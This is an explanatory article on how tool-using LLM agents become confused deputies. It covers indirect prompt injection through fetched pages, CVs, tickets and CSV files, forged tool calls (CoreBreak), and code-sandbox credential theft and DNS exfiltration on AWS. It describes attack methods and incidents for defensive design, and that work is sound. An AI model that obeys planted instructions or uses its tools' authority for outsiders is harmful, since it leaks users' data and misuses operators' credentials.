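# Tool abuse in LLM agents: inherited authority, confused deputies and request forgery through citation fetchers

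## What is a confused deputy, and why is an agent with tools one?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is an LLM together with software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a web page or querying a database. Developers call the functions that perform these actions *tools*. Every tool has some *authority*, meaning everything it can cause to happen through its credentials, network position, file access and write permissions. For example, a database tool gets authority from the database password it holds, and a page-fetching tool gets it from the network access of the server it runs on.

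Tool abuse is the use of an agent's authority by somebody who does not hold that authority. The attacker influences the agent, often by planting text where the agent will come across it, and the agent uses its password on their behalf, so they never need to steal it. Decades before language models existed, security engineers named this pattern the *confused deputy*, a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority.

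Consider a company that gives its staff a research assistant built on an LLM. The company is invented, but its four tools are ordinary ones:

- `fetch_url` opens a web address and returns the text of the page, so that the assistant can read pages and cite them.
- `run_code` executes a short program and returns the output.
- `query_db` runs a query against the company's customer records and support tickets.
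- `send_email` sends mail from a company account.

An employee might ask the assistant what customers have complained about since the last release, and whether the supplier of the payment software has published anything on the subject. The employee only types the question, while the database password and the mail account belong to the assistant.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The research assistant would run in much the same way:

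1. The *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the employee's question.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates text. This is either an answer for the employee or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it might be `query_db` with a query for recent tickets.
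3. The runtime receives the tool call and executes it. The model has only produced a few words in an agreed format; the runtime is what contacts the database.
4. The runtime appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt.
5. The loop goes round until the model produces a message for the employee instead of another tool call.

A single question can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. He also mentions, as a point about efficiency, that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one: each step adds to the end and leaves the rest alone. This matters for security too. A web page that the assistant fetched at step two is still part of the input when the model picks an action at step nine, and it stays there when the employee asks a follow-up question. (When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which may or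 may not carry the page's content along.)

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The prompt does have internal structure. OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models assigns every message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Software then converts the messages, in order, into a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. Special markers show where each message begins and ends and which role it has. Tool output goes into the sequence in the same way, as a marker, the tool's name and then the text. The roles are also ranked for cases where instructions conflict, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom.

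So a web page is supposed to have the lowest rank of anything in the prompt, but no separate code enforces that ranking. An operating system decides whether a program may open a file by running code whose result does not depend on the file's contents. The model instead relies on a pattern it learned in training, which it may fail to apply, and it has to apply that pattern while processing the same text the ranking is supposed to restrain.

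A model should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models distinguish user text from tool text internally. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using the same passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then ran the classifiers on conversations with missing or wrong labels. The classifiers still sorted the text largely by how it sounded, and a passage written the way a user writes registered as user text even under a tool label. For the models they examined, the label is therefore one cue among several, and the author of a web page controls the others, including writing style.

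In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form that the database then executes as a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. This works because the engine treats commands and data differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction, since it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

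His example is a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the system beyond sending in the document. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing into it. But a model that retrieves documents also takes in text from whoever wrote them. Greshake and colleagues showed on systems of the time, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, that such text could take over the model's behaviour, including whether and how an application called other services. An attacker could put the text on a public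 page and wait for a search to turn it up, or email it to somebody whose assistant reads the mail.

For the research assistant, `fetch_url` is the obvious way in. `query_db` is another, because it returns support tickets, and anyone who can file a ticket can add text to the company's database. The design of the loop allows planted instructions to reach the model's decision, though how often a given model follows them varies a good deal and has to be measured.

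### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. He calls the account a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. Ordinary customers weren't allowed to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let a program write files in its own directory.

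The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output, and the records were lost.

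Every check in this story gave the correct result. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and to name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Hardy asks who is to blame, and goes through the repairs that a programmer would think of first:

- The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory. But customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
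- It could refuse any name in SYSX. But that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might legitimately want output there.
- It could refuse (SYSX)BILL in particular. But SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared.

Revoking the license would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from collecting the statistics, which was why it had the license. Limiting the license to STAT, the one file the compiler needed, would not have been enough either, because Hardy notes that STAT also needs protection. A customer could have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics in the same way. The compiler needed the right to write to STAT for one purpose, and the system had no way to record that purpose.

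Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the license that the staff had attached to it. It was supposed to rely on the license when it wrote statistics and on the customer's rights when it wrote debugging output. But the request to open a file looked the same in both cases, and the operating system granted it if either source would do. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, choose one of its two authorities before making a request. This solved the problem with the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, there were other kinds of authority besides access to files, and the changes spread through the system. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

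### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gave the usual definition of the underlying condition, *ambient authority*, as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. File permissions in Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential or specifying which of its rights to use, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

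Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it. (This sense is unrelated to what an AI model is able to do.) In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging output file instead of typing a file name. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to supply, so the compiler would not have to check anything.

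Unix can approximate this. In *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the number a running program uses to refer to an open file. A program cannot get a descriptor by guessing numbers. The compiler can write to the debugging file without being given its name.

Miller and colleagues argue that Hardy's accident cannot happen when naming an object and having the right to it always go together, because nobody can then name an object they have no access to and have the deputy supply the missing right. But they caution that removing ambient authority does not by itself guarantee an unconfused deputy. A deputy that holds several separate permissions can still try each one until one works, so it also has to keep track of what each permission is for.

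### From the compiler to the agent

Suppose an employee asks the research assistant to summarise a competitor's product page, and the page contains instructions to look up the largest customers and mail the list to an outside address. If the model produces the corresponding tool calls, every check passes, as at Tymshare. The runtime confirms that both tools exist and that the arguments are well formed, the database accepts the password, and the mail server accepts the account.

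| | Hardy's compiler | The research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The model and its runtime |
| Authority attached to it | License to write in SYSX | Database password, mail account, network position |
| Party without that authority | The customer | The author of the page |
| What that party supplies | A file name | Text |
| Check that passes | May the compiler write in SYSX? | May this password read these records? |
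| Check that is missing | May the customer write to BILL? | Does anyone entitled to this list want it sent? |

The closest match among the four tools is `fetch_url`. An outsider supplies a name, in this case a web address, and a server opens it from a position on the network that can reach places the outsider cannot. On the web, this problem is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). As before, removing the access is not a workable repair, because an assistant without `query_db` cannot answer questions about customers, even though it can no longer leak their records.

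*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes three differences between agents and the operating-system case. The first is that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Hardy's compiler opened files at certain points in its code, and a programmer could have found them all. There is no comparable list of the situations in which a model will call `send_email`, and the same prompt may produce the call on one run but not the next.

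They also observe that the hostile request arrives as content, inside a document or a tool's response. Tymshare's customer could choose only the name of the output file, whereas the author of a web page can influence which tools the agent calls, with what arguments and in what order.

The remaining difference they identify is that authority in an agent system passes from the user through the company that deploys the agent, the runtime and perhaps further agents to the services at the end. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was read-only, and the second agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can identify the caller but has no way to tell that a stranger's email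 prompted the call.

Another difference may matter most for the choice of remedy. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also named the wrong file, so checking the request against that person's rights would have been enough. The employee who runs the research assistant has done nothing wrong and may well be entitled to read every customer record in the database, so the same check would let the query through. Each call needs its own decision, which has to take into account the call's arguments and where the idea for it came from.

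David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, but that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the likelihood and the damage. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about capabilities, Hardy's own remedy. They write that if a component can use only the references it has received, planted text cannot make it use unrelated authority, although they found no agent framework that enforces this from end to end. The two positions are compatible because David C's claim is about the model and theirs is about the system around it. If the runtime gives the assistant no reference to the customer database during a task about a competitor's product page, that protects the database even if the model is confused.

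But many tasks need both the database and the mail account. The agent then has legitimate access to both, and the language model has to keep track of what each is for, which Miller and colleagues said capabilities could not guarantee. *DelegateGuard* (2026) builds a capability system for agents that pass tasks to one another, and proves a limit on what capabilities can do. They can stop an agent from sending data to a destination outside its grant, but no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what is sent can prevent a leak to a permitted destination that an outsider can observe. For example, if the research assistant may write to a supplier, a capability for the supplier's address lets it send the entire customer list as well as a two-line question.

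David C concludes that designers should assume a successful injection can do anything the attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the research assistant, that means designing as if anyone who can file a support ticket could call `query_db` and `send_email`.

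## Whose authority does a tool call use, and who checks it?

Every tool call ends at a system that has to accept or refuse it, such as a database, a mail server or a file system. The answer depends on the authority that arrives with the call. In the research assistant, that authority can come from four places:

- The agent's service account, an identity that belongs to the software and not to any person. `query_db` logs in with the assistant's own database password, whichever employee typed the question.
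- A token that the user delegates. The employee logs in and consents to let the assistant act for them, and the runtime attaches the resulting token to its requests. `send_email` would work this way if it sent from the employee's mailbox instead of a company account.
- The machine's position on the network. `fetch_url` can open an internal page that has no login, because its server is inside the company's network.
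- Mounted files, meaning folders that the operator has attached to the machine. A program started by `run_code` can read whatever is in them, including any passwords that somebody left there.

Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), calls the service account "agent auth" and the delegated token "user auth". Tools in the same agent can differ in which they use, so a developer has to work out the agent's authority tool by tool.

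Only the delegated token identifies the person who asked. With a service account, every action looks like the agent's own, so Google advises developers to keep logs that attribute actions to users. Google Cloud's Agent Identity gives each agent its own identity instead of a shared service account and records both the agent and the delegating user in audit logs. These logs help investigators afterwards, but the database still grants or denies access based on whichever identity reaches it.

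### When the user has fewer rights than the agent

Suppose a junior employee may not read customer records, but the assistant's database password allows it. The employee asks the assistant, and the assistant answers. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express this as a condition on a permission graph. The graph has a node for every user, agent, tool and data store, and a set R of edges. An edge (a, b) means that a has permission to access or influence b. When an agent accesses a target for a logged-in user, it is a confused deputy if

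(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

A confused deputy problem can arise when an agent is allowed to access a target but the user is not. For example, an employee who has no permission to access the HR database asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The agent has permission because it also does administrative work. If it runs the query, it uses its own rights when it should have used the employee's.

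The condition is easy to evaluate because both halves are lookups in the kind of access-control list companies already keep, and neither depends on how the employee worded the request.

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant as a demonstration. A patient logged in to a web page and chatted with a model (Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024) that had one tool, which took a patient number and returned that patient's medical history. The web application checked the login, but the tool fetched the history for whatever number the model supplied. When the logged-in patient asked for another patient's history by number, the assistant returned it.

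Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt restricting the model to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But the patient could still get the other patient's record by asking the assistant to analyse an HTML file whose hidden text said the record was needed for the analysis. Quarkslab gives no success rates, and a few demonstrations on an old, small model are little evidence of how often current models would comply. The fix doesn't depend on that rate, because Quarkslab changed the tool to compare the requested patient number with the one in the login session and refuse if they differ. With that check in place, the hidden text failed even under the original, weaker system prompt. A simpler version takes the patient number from the session instead of the tool's arguments, so the model can't supply the wrong one.

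In 2026 Meta lacked a comparable check on real accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives the company's version of events. Instagram had an AI-assisted support tool that let people who were locked out request a password reset link by email. The system should have checked that the address they gave matched the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link to an address with no connection to the account. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Meta maintains that the support tool itself worked as intended.

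Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and gives 17 April as the start of the breach, which Meta discovered on 31 May. The letter describes the count of 37 users in Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the accounts' real owners. The total is presumably an upper bound too.

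Press reports differ from the letter on two points. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* relayed hackers' claims that they had asked the chatbot to change the email address on the account, whereas the letter mentions only a reset link going to the wrong address. And both Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attack worked even against two-factor authentication. Meta knows its own system but has an interest in describing the failure narrowly, while the early reports relied heavily on outside researchers and on material circulating on Telegram. (A different incident at Meta, in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), involved an agent whose actions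 exposed sensitive data to employees.)

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* uses the Instagram case as its main example. The case fits the confused deputy pattern because the stranger had no right to the account, but the support system had the right to reset its password. The article also points out that such checks go missing because human support workers used to do some of them informally. A worker might have balked at sending a celebrity's reset link to a new address, but nobody had turned that judgement into code.

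It proposes checking that the login session belongs to the account's owner, using a check the chat can't influence. That would work for most support tasks, but it isn't enough for account recovery, because a locked-out user has no login session. The system needs other evidence of ownership, which in this case was the email address already on file. Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

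### Giving the agent the user's rights

Where the user can log in, a general remedy is to have the agent act with the user's rights. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* warns that an assistant using its own service account is prone to confused-deputy attacks by its users, and recommends delegated authorization instead. The receiving system then checks the employee's token. In Siu and colleagues' terms, the agent's edges for that task are now the employee's edges, so the condition cannot hold, because there is no target that the agent may access and the employee may not. If an employee asks for everybody's salaries, the HR database refuses the request.

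Delegation does not protect against the competitor's product page from earlier, which contained planted instructions to mail out a customer list. If a sales manager asked for the summary, the database and the mail server both accept the manager's token. Whoever wrote the page lacks the rights to do this, but none of the requests identify that person.

Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for the case of the under-privileged user and classify the product page as indirect prompt injection. Under the broader definition used here, both are confused deputy cases. In their definition, indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. The product page meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on the user's permissions, so matching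 the agent's rights to the user's does not change whether they hold.

This condition is also much harder to evaluate than the one about salaries, because it requires knowing which text caused the action, where that text came from, and whether the action serves the user's purpose. Siu and colleagues represent these judgements as oracles, idealised functions that they don't claim anyone can build perfectly. Real systems can only approximate them, for instance by having another language model assess whether an action fits the task.

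Another of their examples shows a problem with the definition. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe site contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, but they also accept that buying the ingredients with that method serves the user's objective. Their combined formula for a secure action allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, because otherwise the assistant could not follow a recipe. As written, the formula's test for who gave the instruction therefore permits the payment. The solution is presumably to judge the payment method separately from the purchase, which means examining a call's arguments as well as its purpose.

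Delegation can give a stranger more power than a service account would. An operator can restrict a service account to read-only access, as in one of Google's examples, so that the model cannot use it to change data. A delegated token carries permissions in bundles defined by the service, and Google notes that these are often broader than the agent requires. Suppose the company replaces the assistant's read-only database password with the employee's own token. Junior employees lose access that they should never have had, but when a manager uses the assistant, the author of a web page that it reads may gain the power to edit records.

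Delegation also doesn't help when a tool's authority doesn't come from a credential. If `fetch_url` can open an internal page because of where its server is on the network, no user token is involved. `run_code` also needs no user token to read the files mounted for it.

### Tool gating and per-call authorization

Apart from choosing an identity, a developer can restrict the calls themselves. *Tool gating* means deciding in advance which tools an agent gets. *Per-call authorization* means deciding, each time, whether to allow this call with these argument values for this *principal*, the person or program on whose behalf the agent is acting. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks conflate the two. (He calls tool gating "capability gating".)

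In the research assistant, gating determines whether the model can call `send_email`, but not whether a message goes to the employee's manager or to a stranger. Runtimes often also validate a call against a schema, which describes the form each argument should take, but an attacker's email address passes this check if it is correctly formatted.

A per-call check has to compare the model's arguments with something the model did not supply. Quarkslab's repair uses the patient number from the login session. Google's ADK has a more general mechanism, in which a tool receives arguments from the model and a context object that the developer can set. The documentation sketches a database tool whose context lists the permitted tables and allows only read queries. The tool works out which tables a query touches and returns an error if any is not on the list.

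If the developer cannot modify a tool, ADK can first run a callback, a function that inspects the call and may block it. The callback might check, for example, that a user ID in the arguments matches the logged-in user. Google cautions that this may not work when the arguments lack the information the check needs. A call to `send_email` includes the recipient and the text, but not whether the instruction to write to that recipient came from the employee or from a web page.

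The check also has to cover every argument that matters. Amazon Web Services' *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents. An operator could bind a credential in the kit's web request tool to a list of approved hostnames, so that the tool would send it only to those hosts. But the tool also let the model set a proxy, an intermediate server through which a request travels, so approving the destination was not enough.

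### An audit of three agent toolkits

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain (together with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are general frameworks for building agents, and Stripe's toolkit connects agents to its payment services. He read the public source code at fixed versions to see whether each one's default code runs a deterministic check on the actual argument values in the model's tool call before the tool takes effect. The code also had to refuse the call if the values failed the check or the check itself broke.

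LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex all have tool gating, but none has such a check by default. In LangChain and LangGraph, the runtime looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, but these can't reliably block a call through their return value, unlike callbacks in Google's ADK. Developers can also add a component that asks a person for approval, but it is off by default. LlamaIndex's core code likewise looks up the tool by name and passes it the model's arguments. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the runtime reports this to the model and does not treat it as a security event.

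The Stripe toolkit has the most direct access to money. A developer can limit the available actions and use an API key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, the public code forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer and redirect URL, among others. A key that permits refunds also permits one that the model issues because of instructions in an email, even if the customer is owed nothing.

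To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool that changes which account receives a merchant's payouts and connected it to a simulated payment service. He then gave LangChain a fixed model output that named an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal code made the change. He got the same result with LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, an authorization layer that he also wrote, refused the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list of allowed accounts. Since he wrote the model's output by hand, the demonstration shows how the runtime handles such a call but not how often a real model would produce one, which he examines in a separate sweep of 27 models.

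The audit has one author, who is also proposing a remedy. It covers only public code, and he could not examine the internals of Stripe's remote server for agents, which may do more checking. He tested no live service and does not claim a vulnerability in any of the toolkits. He describes the results as design choices that leave authorization to the developer. A deployment becomes a confused deputy only if the developer exposes tools with real effects and relies on the defaults.

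That seems right, and it partly excuses the toolkits. A general framework cannot know which payout account belongs to which merchant, so developers will always have to do some of this work. But if a developer installs one of these toolkits and adds nothing, a steered agent's call goes through little more than a name lookup and a format check. With Stripe's toolkit, the key's limits also apply, but they may well allow the payment.

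### Tool calls that no model produced

Runtimes can also execute tool calls that no model made. In August 2026 Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company called Stealth, presented a set of flaws that allow this at the Black Hat security conference, and they call the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported that software from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data in the form of a tool call without checking that a model had produced it. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so the system prompt and any filters on the model's output were irrelevant. Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, an account of the talk, distinguishes this from prompt injection, since the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model of anything.

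The flaws differed a good deal in what an attacker needed:

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the runtime accepted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Authenticated access to the service | A tool call in the last message of a request | Reject tool calls that the caller supplies |
| Google ADK for Python, tool confirmations | The ability to alter or add to a session's history | A forged approval for a sensitive tool | Match the approval to the original call |
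| Google ADK for Python, resumable mode | The ability to submit user messages containing function calls | Those function calls, as instructions to run tools | Reject function calls in user messages |
| Vercel's adapters for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox, in an active session with tools outside the sandbox | Requests from any process whose command line contained an approved script's path | Require a one-time authorization tied to a call from the model |

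The AWS flaw follows from the design of the agent loop. The runtime executes any tool call in the latest message. Normally only the model writes these calls, but at AWS an authenticated caller could write one too. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the caller could reach only the tools configured for that agent, so an attacker gained nothing if the agent had no tools. AWS fixed the managed service before publishing the bulletin, and customers did not have to do anything.

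The open-source Strands code has a similar shortcut, which was still there on 5 August. The researchers say the AWS service is built on this code. In April a contributor proposed removing the shortcut, but the proposal was closed in June without being merged. According to the researchers, AWS regards this as the customer's responsibility. Its documentation now tells developers to build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can influence. An application that does this is not exposed through this route, but it may be exposed if it accepts structured messages from untrusted callers or lets them alter stored history.

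The more serious flaw in Google's ADK affected human approval. A developer can mark a tool as needing confirmation, and the runtime then holds the call until a person approves it. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the arguments in the confirmation matched those in the original call. Somebody who could add events to the session's history could therefore forge an approval for a call that no person had seen. Google fixed this in ADK 2.5.0, along with the flaw in resumable mode, which has no CVE of its own. Resumable mode is off by default.

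Vercel's adapters run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and a relay passes requests from the sandbox to tools on the host machine. NIST's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, on the Codex adapter, lists secret lookups, deployment operations and calls to cloud services among the things these tools might do. The relay accepted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. An attacker needed code already running in the sandbox, but a malicious package that the agent had installed could meet that test and use the host's tools without any call from the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) describes the same weakness in the OpenCode adapter.

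The severity scores reflect these differences. On the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10, Google's forged-approval flaw scored 9.3, AWS's flaw scored 8.6 and Vercel's flaws scored 6.3 each. The advisories do not cover whether anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed, and Ingber and Ivgi have not released their demonstration code.

Vercel's fix checks that each request matches a call the model actually made, with the same tool name and input. It does not check whether anyone entitled to the result wanted the call, so a call that an attacker induced through text on a web page still passes. Quarkslab's check runs at the tool and compares the argument values with the login session. It would refuse a request for another patient's record whether the request came from a manipulated model or a forged message, provided that every route to the tool passes through the check and the attacker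 cannot alter the session.

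## What does an attacker gain from a code sandbox or a database connector?

Quarkslab could fix its medical assistant by checking one argument, the patient number, against the login session. That kind of check is much harder for `run_code` and `query_db`, because the main argument to each is a program, in Python or SQL, and a runtime cannot determine everything a program will do from its text. So developers mostly limit what the program can reach, using a sandbox for `run_code` and the database's own permissions for `query_db`. An attacker who steers the agent gains access to whatever those limits allow.

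### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox lets an operator run untrusted code without endangering the machine underneath, the host. It isolates three things:

- **Processes.** The code cannot see or interfere with other programs on the host.
- **Files.** The code has its own disk and cannot open the host's files.
- **Network.** The code can connect only to places that the operator allows, or to nothing at all.

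The weakest kind of sandbox is a filter that rejects certain keywords and functions before the code runs. A container, such as one created with Docker, gives the code its own view of processes and files but shares the host's operating system kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which makes it harder to escape than a container.

All of this protects the host. It does nothing for the data inside the sandbox, and an agent's sandbox usually contains quite a lot:

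- Uploaded files. If an employee asks the research assistant to chart a spreadsheet of complaints, the runtime has to copy the spreadsheet into the sandbox.
- Environment variables, which are named settings that programs on a machine can read. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in them.
- Cloud credentials. Many cloud machines have an instance metadata service, an internal address that gives software its configuration and access tokens.
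- Name lookup, the service that turns a name such as example.com into a numeric network address.

An attacker who gets `run_code` to execute a program of their choosing can read the files, settings and credentials in the sandbox without escaping it. They then need a way to get the data out, such as the network or the program's output, which the runtime returns to the model. Operators cannot remove the output, because a code tool would be useless without it.

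### Code execution flaws in LLM frameworks

Many early frameworks for LLM applications had no sandbox. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies the resulting remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities, which let an outsider run code on somebody else's server. Its tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for functions that execute code, such as Python's `exec`, then traces the calls backwards to see whether an application developer would reach those functions through ordinary use of the framework. If so, and if the code comes from the model, a user may be able to run code on the server by asking the model to write it.

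A study of 11 LLM frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, found 20 flaws in ten of them. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the flaws. They usually occurred because the framework executed whatever the model wrote without checking it.

PandasAI, which answers questions about tables of data, did have a sandbox, of the keyword-filter kind. Liu and colleagues got past it using features of Python itself. A filter like this has to anticipate every way of expressing a forbidden operation, and a general programming language offers a great many. Auto-GPT was the one framework in which they found nothing, because it ran each piece of code in a Docker container. (Other researchers had already found a way out of that container, by overwriting one of its configuration files.)

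Next they tried attacks on 51 applications and succeeded against 17. They achieved remote code execution (RCE) in 16 and SQL injection in one. In 14 cases an attacker could take control of the server, and in four of those could become its administrator.

The overall attack success rate of one in three makes the applications look safer than they were. Of the 34 that resisted, 13 malfunctioned during the test and 10 could not execute code. Twenty applications passed an early test that checked whether they were really executing code or just showing output the model had made up, and 16 of those 20 were exploitable.

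A few of the applications that resisted attack ran the generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server. Liu and colleagues say this eliminates the RCE flaw but slows loading and limits the choice of software libraries. It does protect the server, but they assumed that the attacker was the person typing. If planted text steers the model, the code runs in an innocent user's browser.

These results concern software from 2023 and early 2024, and the frameworks have changed since, but flaws of this type persist. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, found that three kinds of flaw much older than language models dominate: code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization. Deserialization turns stored data back into a program's objects and, if done carelessly, can run code hidden in the data.

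Remote code execution (RCE) flaws also occur in components that people don't usually think of as code tools. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* describes one in Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into database queries. Liu and colleagues found a flaw in the same library and attributed it to unchecked code execution. A team that installed Vanna.AI as a database connector had therefore also installed an unsandboxed code runner. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collects 116 flaws in LLM systems and the software around them, cites an advisory for RCE in vLLM, a program for serving models. That flaw was in the code that parses the model's tool calls, so a server could be at risk before any tool had run.

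### Amazon's hosted interpreter

Developers can now rent a sandbox from a cloud provider. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service also affected by the CoreBreak flaws, includes a Code Interpreter that runs each session in a microVM. AWS originally described its "Sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". In 2025 and 2026, three security teams found ways around this isolation without breaking out of the microVM.

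Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes how code in Sandbox mode could obtain AWS credentials. The code could still use S3, the AWS storage service, through its ordinary programming interface, so Sonrai inferred that the sandbox must contain credentials for an AWS role (a named set of permissions). It found them in the microVM's metadata service. AWS rejected submitted code that contained the service's address, but it checked only the literal text, so a program could get past the check by assembling the address as it ran.

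Sonrai's program printed the credentials, and Sonrai then used them from a computer outside the sandbox. The sandbox could not connect to most AWS services, so the role's permissions for those services worked only from outside. AWS logged these actions as the interpreter's, which makes the theft hard to spot. AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for not giving the role excessive permissions.

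Sonrai's attacker already had permission to run code in the interpreter and could read its output. An outsider who steers an agent doesn't see that output, so they need another way to get data out of the sandbox. BeyondTrust (2026) found that DNS lookups can be used for this.

When a program looks up a domain name, the request passes through a chain of servers to one that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore receive data in the name being looked up and send data back in the answer, without the program ever connecting directly to the owner's machine. Sandbox mode blocked connections to the internet but answered lookups for any public name. BeyondTrust used these lookups as a two-way channel to operate the interpreter remotely.

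In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the attack began with instructions planted in a CSV file (a plain-text spreadsheet). A model asked to analyse the file would read them and could include the attacker's commands in the code it wrote for the interpreter. BeyondTrust then used the interpreter's role to read invented customer records and API keys from S3 and sent them out through lookups.

How much a real attacker could take depended on the role. According to BeyondTrust, a default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket (storage container) in the customer's account, and had full access to a database service and to the store where customers keep passwords and keys. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, independently reported the lookup problem to AWS. It says customers often trust the isolation of sandboxed interpreters and so attach powerful roles that they would never give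 an interpreter with internet access. If so, that trust increased the damage a leak could do.

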